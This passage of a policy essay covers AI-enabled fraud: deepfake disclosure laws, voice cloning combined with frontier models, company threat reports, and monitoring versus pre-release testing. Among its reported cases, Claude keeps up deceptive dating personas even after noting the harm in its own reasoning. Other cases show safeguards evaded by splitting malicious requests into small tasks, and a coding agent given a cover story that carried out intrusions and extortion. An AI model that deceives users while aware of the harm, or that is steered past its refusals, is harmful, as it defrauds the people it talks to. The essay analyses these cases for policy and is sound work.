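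People and companies that use AI to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. According to PPC Land, the European Commission's examples of a deepfake include a synthetic avatar of a chief executive addressing employees, which is much like the fake video in the Arup case. The Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) exempt purely personal use, but treat any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. A career scammer is therefore legally required to label a deepfake of a finance chief, but will ignore that requirement.

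The marking duty is more promising because it falls on the company that supplies the tool, but the mark can't warn an employee during a call unless her phone or the meeting software checks for it. The duty also doesn't cover every free model. The Commission applies Article 50 to open-source AI systems, but not to components such as a model released on its own. It only encourages developers of those components to build in marking. Zyphra released ZONOS3-Mini with software to run it, so it could arguably count as either a system or a component.

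The US Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the law on robocalls, so callers generally need the recipient's consent to use them. The FTC's impersonation rule, in force since April 2024, prohibits posing as a government body, a business or one of their officers. It therefore covers someone posing as a company's finance chief, but not someone posing as the victim's grandson. In March 2025, Consumer Reports was still urging the FTC to finalise a rule against impersonating individuals, in its *Petition to the FTC and state Attorneys General* (2025).

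Laws on digital likenesses protect the person whose voice or face someone copies. The Consumer Federation argues that Speechify violates Tennessee's ELVIS Act and the digital forgery laws of Pennsylvania and Washington State. The NO FAKES Act would create the first nationwide right over AI copies of a person's voice and likeness, and would make platforms liable for up to $750,000 per work (Tech Times, *NO FAKES Act Heads to Senate Vote June 18*, 2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on June 18 (Manfredi, *Senate Judiciary Committee Clears No Fakes Act*, 2026), and lawmakers were still debating it on November 21 (Galindo, *Bryan Lourd Urges Congress to Pass NO FAKES Act*, 2026).

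The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, argues in *Tell Congress* (Trendacosta, 2026) that the bill would add another layer of internet censorship without addressing the real privacy harms. For fraud, a bigger weakness is that likeness rights belong to the person imitated, so an executive could sue over the use of her voice even though her employer lost the money. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) describes a duty for online platforms to remove unlicensed deepfakes, but this would not help with private phone calls, which are not posted on a platform.

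### A frontier model with a borrowed voice

A speech model only reads out the text it receives, so a scammer who uses nothing else has to write a script in advance or type replies during the call. The Arup fraudsters apparently avoided having to reply live by playing a recorded video and ending the meeting early.

A frontier model can decide what a cloned voice says in a conversation. Speech recognition software transcribes the victim's words, the frontier model chooses a reply, and the speech model says it in the cloned voice. The frontier model can also research the company beforehand and follow up by email. Researchers built a similar system for the 2024 experiment with automated phone calls to volunteers, and the components have improved since.

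Testing the two models separately can badly underestimate what they do together. Suppose an employee pays only if the voice sounds right and the caller answers her questions well, and that these chances are independent. The numbers are invented:

| Caller | Voice sounds right | Answers are good | Employee pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cloned voice reading a fixed script | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Frontier model with a generic voice | 5% | 70% | 3.5% |
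| Frontier model with a cloned voice | 60% | 70% | 42% |

Testing either model alone would suggest a minor risk. The combination's success rate is more than four times the sum of the rates in the other two rows, because each model removes the other's main weakness.

That comparison overstates the frontier model's contribution, though, because a skilled human with a cloned voice might also answer 70% of the time and reach the same 42%. In that case the model makes the fraud no more convincing, but it does add scale, since software can hold hundreds of calls at once and a person can hold only one.

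The Commission's guidelines come close to covering the combined system. They require AI agents that deal with people, for example by managing correspondence or negotiating contracts, to disclose that they are artificial and whom they are acting for. This should restrain companies that sell calling agents. But a criminal who connects the models and runs the result under his own control probably becomes the provider of a new system, so the duty to disclose falls on him.

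A frontier developer could test the combination by giving its model a widely available speech tool. Developers already test this way for other risks. OpenAI's highest cyber tier, for example, refers to a "tool-augmented model", and its highest biological tier covers a model connected to laboratory equipment.

### Are frontier frameworks the wrong instrument?

Many people would object to bringing voice cloning itself into frontier frameworks, which rely on testing a model and holding it back if it is too dangerous. That approach suits a handful of companies with expensive models, but not a model that fits on a phone, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

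Lowering the compute thresholds enough to include ZONOS3-Mini would also bring in a great many small models that have nothing to do with deception. In 2025 the Commission instead raised its threshold for general-purpose models, after deciding that some of the smaller examples in its draft, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were not the kind of model the law should cover.

Voice generation also has ordinary uses. Speechify's founder, for example, started the company to help with his dyslexia. Restricting every convincing voice model would hurt people who need one, and criminals would keep the copies they already have. Consent checks, labeling requirements for synthetic audio and consumer protection law can target misuse more precisely.

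These objections are persuasive for the speech model but not for the frontier model that directs it, whose developer already has a testing programme.

OpenAI prefers monitoring accounts to testing for harmful manipulation before release, but monitoring can't catch a scammer who runs an open-weight language model (one that anyone can download) on the same computer as the speech model. Testing the two models together would at least show the developer how much its own model adds to what that scammer can already do.

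## What happens to a risk that no tracked category covers?

A developer can still act against scams that fall outside its framework by forbidding fraud in its usage policy, training its models to refuse, filtering requests, and banning suspicious accounts. For persuasion, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also relies on the Model Spec, a document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. These measures catch criminals, but none of them requires OpenAI to find out how good a model is at fraud before releasing it.

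Refusals work best when a request looks criminal. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian operator who used free Claude accounts to build fake login pages and spyware. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into small, harmless-looking web development tasks.

Romantic messages look harmless. In another of Anthropic's cases, a China-based studio used Claude to build more than 20 dating apps and to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people. These users paid for credits to send messages and had been told that everyone on the apps was human. They and the personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages, an average of at most about 94 per user. Roughly one profile in four belonged to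 a real gig worker, who could make the video calls that the AI personas had to avoid.

The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single chat revealed the deception or how the studio made money. Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude identified the harm in its written reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but still stayed in character. Anthropic eventually banned the accounts and alerted the other AI companies whose models the studio was using.

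### What the companies' threat reports describe

Companies publish cases like this in threat reports. Two of the seven cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) are scams that very likely originated in Cambodia. One was a fake dating agency for young Indonesian men. Paid advertisements led them to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent them on to Telegram. There, automated replies and staff using ChatGPT persuaded them to pay for a series of increasingly expensive "missions". The scammers also used ChatGPT to write daily reports estimating how much they could take from each victim in a final payment.

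The other scam targeted people who had already lost money to fraud. The criminals posed as lawyers who could recover it, and one of their websites imitated the FBI's complaint centre. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation, but also to make fake bar association membership cards.

OpenAI's June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), covers two influence campaigns and no scams. In July, OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) described another Cambodian network, which ran investment, romance and gambling scams and impersonated the police. OpenAI started investigating after a tip from WhatsApp. The network used some of its accounts to keep records of workers' debts and fines, and some conversations mentioned escape attempts, so some of the people typing the prompts may have been victims of trafficking.

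Meta can see more of a scam than OpenAI can, because it runs social networks as well as AI models. Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) has case studies of six scam networks, but only one clearly involves AI-generated content. In that case, more than 500,000 accounts and pages used AI-made images to attract people, told them they had won a prize, and then asked for a fee. Meta noticed that a few devices controlled a very large number of accounts. It found another network of 575,000 dormant accounts partly because their Hindi names were unpronounceable.

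| Report | Scams and phishing | What AI did | How the company found it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Two scams among seven cases | Chatted, translated, made fake documents | Not stated |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | None | – | – |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | One network running several scams | Created personas, translated, made fake documents | Tip from WhatsApp |
| Meta, August 2026 | Six scam networks | Made images, in one network | Shared devices, odd names, tips from partners |
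| Anthropic, September 2026 | One scam, at least two operations with phishing | Played dating personas, built phishing tools | Not stated |

The companies tend to file phishing separately from scams. In October 2025, OpenAI published one case, phishing by a group that seemed to serve Chinese intelligence, as *Cyber Operation* (2025) and others as *Scam operations* (2025). Anthropic puts the studio's dating apps under scams and fraud. It puts a Russian espionage group under cyber operations, although the group used AI to register web domains, send phishing emails and check which ones had worked. This looks like sorting by target, since the spies wanted to get into email accounts and the studio wanted money.

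### Extortion against 17 organisations

A campaign from early 2025 combined an intrusion with pressure on people. A criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, according to Jackson and colleagues, who summarise Anthropic's investigation. The criminal gave the agent a cover story, and the agent then scanned thousands of gateways that staff use to log in remotely, broke into networks, collected passwords and copied sensitive data. It also wrote customised ransom notes, with demands of up to $500,000.

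This is clearly cyber offense, because the agent broke into computer systems. But the criminal earned nothing until someone was frightened enough to pay, and frightening them was social engineering. If the criminal had bought the stolen data from another thief and used AI only to write the threats, the victims would have received the same notes, but the AI would have had no part in an intrusion.

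Anthropic (2025) has a separate section on fraud, which covers a romance scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards, and a criminal who used AI to profile victims from "stealer logs", the data that malware copies from infected computers. The last case shows that fraud can depend on someone having hacked the victims.

### What a tracked category would add

If a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold for hacking, a group of senior safety staff reviews the safeguards and advises the company's leaders, who decide whether to release the model. OpenAI also publishes its findings with each frontier model. Its framework requires no such test, decision or published result for fraud.

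Bans can't replace a threshold, because the number of bans can rise for several reasons. If OpenAI banned twice as many scam accounts next year as this year, its new model might be better at scams, more criminals might be using it, or OpenAI might have improved its detection. Testing the model would help show whether it had become better at scams.

Meta shows that a developer can do more, because the results of its fraud tests count towards its release decisions.

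The figures companies publish about misuse are also nearly impossible to compare. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) counts more than 40 networks since February 2024, but combines scams, hacking and influence operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity, and that 67.3% of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. Anthropic's section on scams gives no such total. Anthropic also chose its cases because they were notable or novel, so the inclusion of one scam case doesn't mean scams are rare.

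Companies seem to disagree about how much criminals use AI for social engineering. Meta analysed about a month of requests that its cyber misuse filter had flagged. Nearly 92% involved developing exploits, and fewer than 5% involved social engineering. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds* reports that government-backed groups use AI especially for reconnaissance and social engineering.

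Both could be right, because Meta looked at what people typed into its own assistant, while Google tracks organised groups. Google's evidence also comes from more sources. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on break-ins that Mandiant investigated as well as on Gemini, and the group's November edition also covers other companies' AI tools. Meta's filter may also miss a lot of fraud, because it looks for things like phishing kits and cloned websites, and a scammer may ask only for a kind message to a lonely widow.

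Losses are even harder to establish. The scammers' messages suggest that the fake dating agency was taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. OpenAI also says the evidence is too fragmentary to reliably compare the scams it has disrupted.

### Do incident reports fill the gap?

OpenAI says it may learn of a safety incident from automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators or the press, and then checks whether the law requires a report. California and New York law will almost never require one for fraud. Even if the fake dating agency took $10,000 a day, it would need about 274 years to reach the $1 billion threshold. People also ran too much of the scam for it to count as theft by an unsupervised model.

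The EU's Code of Practice is more likely to require a report, since its rule on serious harm to property sets no dollar figure. But the report goes to the AI Office, so reporting alone wouldn't show the public how common such cases are.

Public databases do include fraud. The AI Incident Database, which collects reported harms and relies heavily on news coverage, has an entry for the Arup fraud. MIT researchers sort the database's incidents by the categories of the MIT AI Risk Repository, so readers can at least find fraud without searching through hacking cases.

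But the database is a poor guide to how much fraud there is, because it can only include incidents that become public and that someone recognises as involving AI. A deepfake of a finance chief makes the news, but someone who spends $60 chatting to a fake girlfriend probably doesn't contact a journalist, and may never learn they were talking to software.

### The case for monitoring after release

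OpenAI uses influence operations as its example when arguing for monitoring over pre-release testing, but the argument also applies to scams. An operator running thousands of personas that are instructed never to admit they are automated is much stronger evidence of fraud than any single romantic message.

Monitoring also leaves legitimate uses alone. OpenAI has said that people use ChatGPT to identify scams more often than scammers use it to commit them, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*. That comparison is weak evidence about the balance of harm, since one scam operation can reach hundreds of people, but it is a good reason not to make models refuse every conversation about fraud.

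The dating apps partly support OpenAI's argument, because refusals failed and Anthropic's investigators found the operation anyway. By then, though, the personas had talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude sometimes identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. A developer could test for this before release by giving a model a companion-app prompt and having a simulated user disclose an illness while paying for each message.

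Bans also have to be fast, because banned operators often come back. Suppose a gang runs for 14 days before a ban and needs three days to set up new accounts. It is then active for 14 of every 17 days, or 82% of the time. If the developer bans it after two days instead, it is active 40% of the time. The three days are a guess, but they are consistent with one known case. After Anthropic banned a platform that gave biology researchers covert access to Claude, its operator was back within days. Some of the platform's users also reached Claude through services with a "zero data retention" arrangement, which hid the content of their requests from Anthropic.

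### Models that nobody can monitor

Monitoring fails once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, because its developer can't read the conversations or close the account.

A consultant who was probably working with Mali's intelligence service used Claude to write software for monitoring about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so Anthropic could ban the consultant from further use of Claude but couldn't shut down the system. A scam gang could similarly use a commercial model to build its software and a downloaded one to talk to victims.

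It is hard to know how many gangs already do this, partly because AI companies mainly see misuse of their own services. OpenAI found that a Chinese official's reports on covert influence operations mentioned locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. Yet the operators in OpenAI's June report used ChatGPT to criticise American AI, and OpenAI says it can't tell why they chose it. The dating-app studio used resellers and throwaway accounts to get access to Claude. For now, at least some operators seem to think commercial models are worth the risk of a ban.

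That could change quickly if open-weight models are good enough. In Meta's simulated scams, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 scored almost as well as Muse Spark. A gang that wants competent, cheap conversation may not need the best model available.

The developer of an open-weight model can therefore act on test results only before releasing it. If equally capable models are already available for download, holding back one more won't protect many people. Testing matters most for the first open-weight model that can run a long scam well, and without testing nobody will know which model that is.

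Even when nobody can monitor the model, parts of the scam remain visible, because the criminals still need to reach victims and collect money. Meta's evidence of shared devices and strange names would have been the same whichever model the criminals used. Meta also says that AI hasn't automated fraud end to end, and that moving and laundering money remain bottlenecks. Banks and payment companies can look for scams at those stages.

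However, social networks can no longer monitor many scams once criminals move their targets to other services. A US centre for elder fraud had to send Meta email addresses linked to scams before Meta found about 2,000 accounts that were doing this. Criminals who impersonate someone to get a payment may not use a social network at all. If a criminal uses a model on his own computer to phone an employee in her boss's voice, the bank that receives the payment order may be the first company with a chance to notice.
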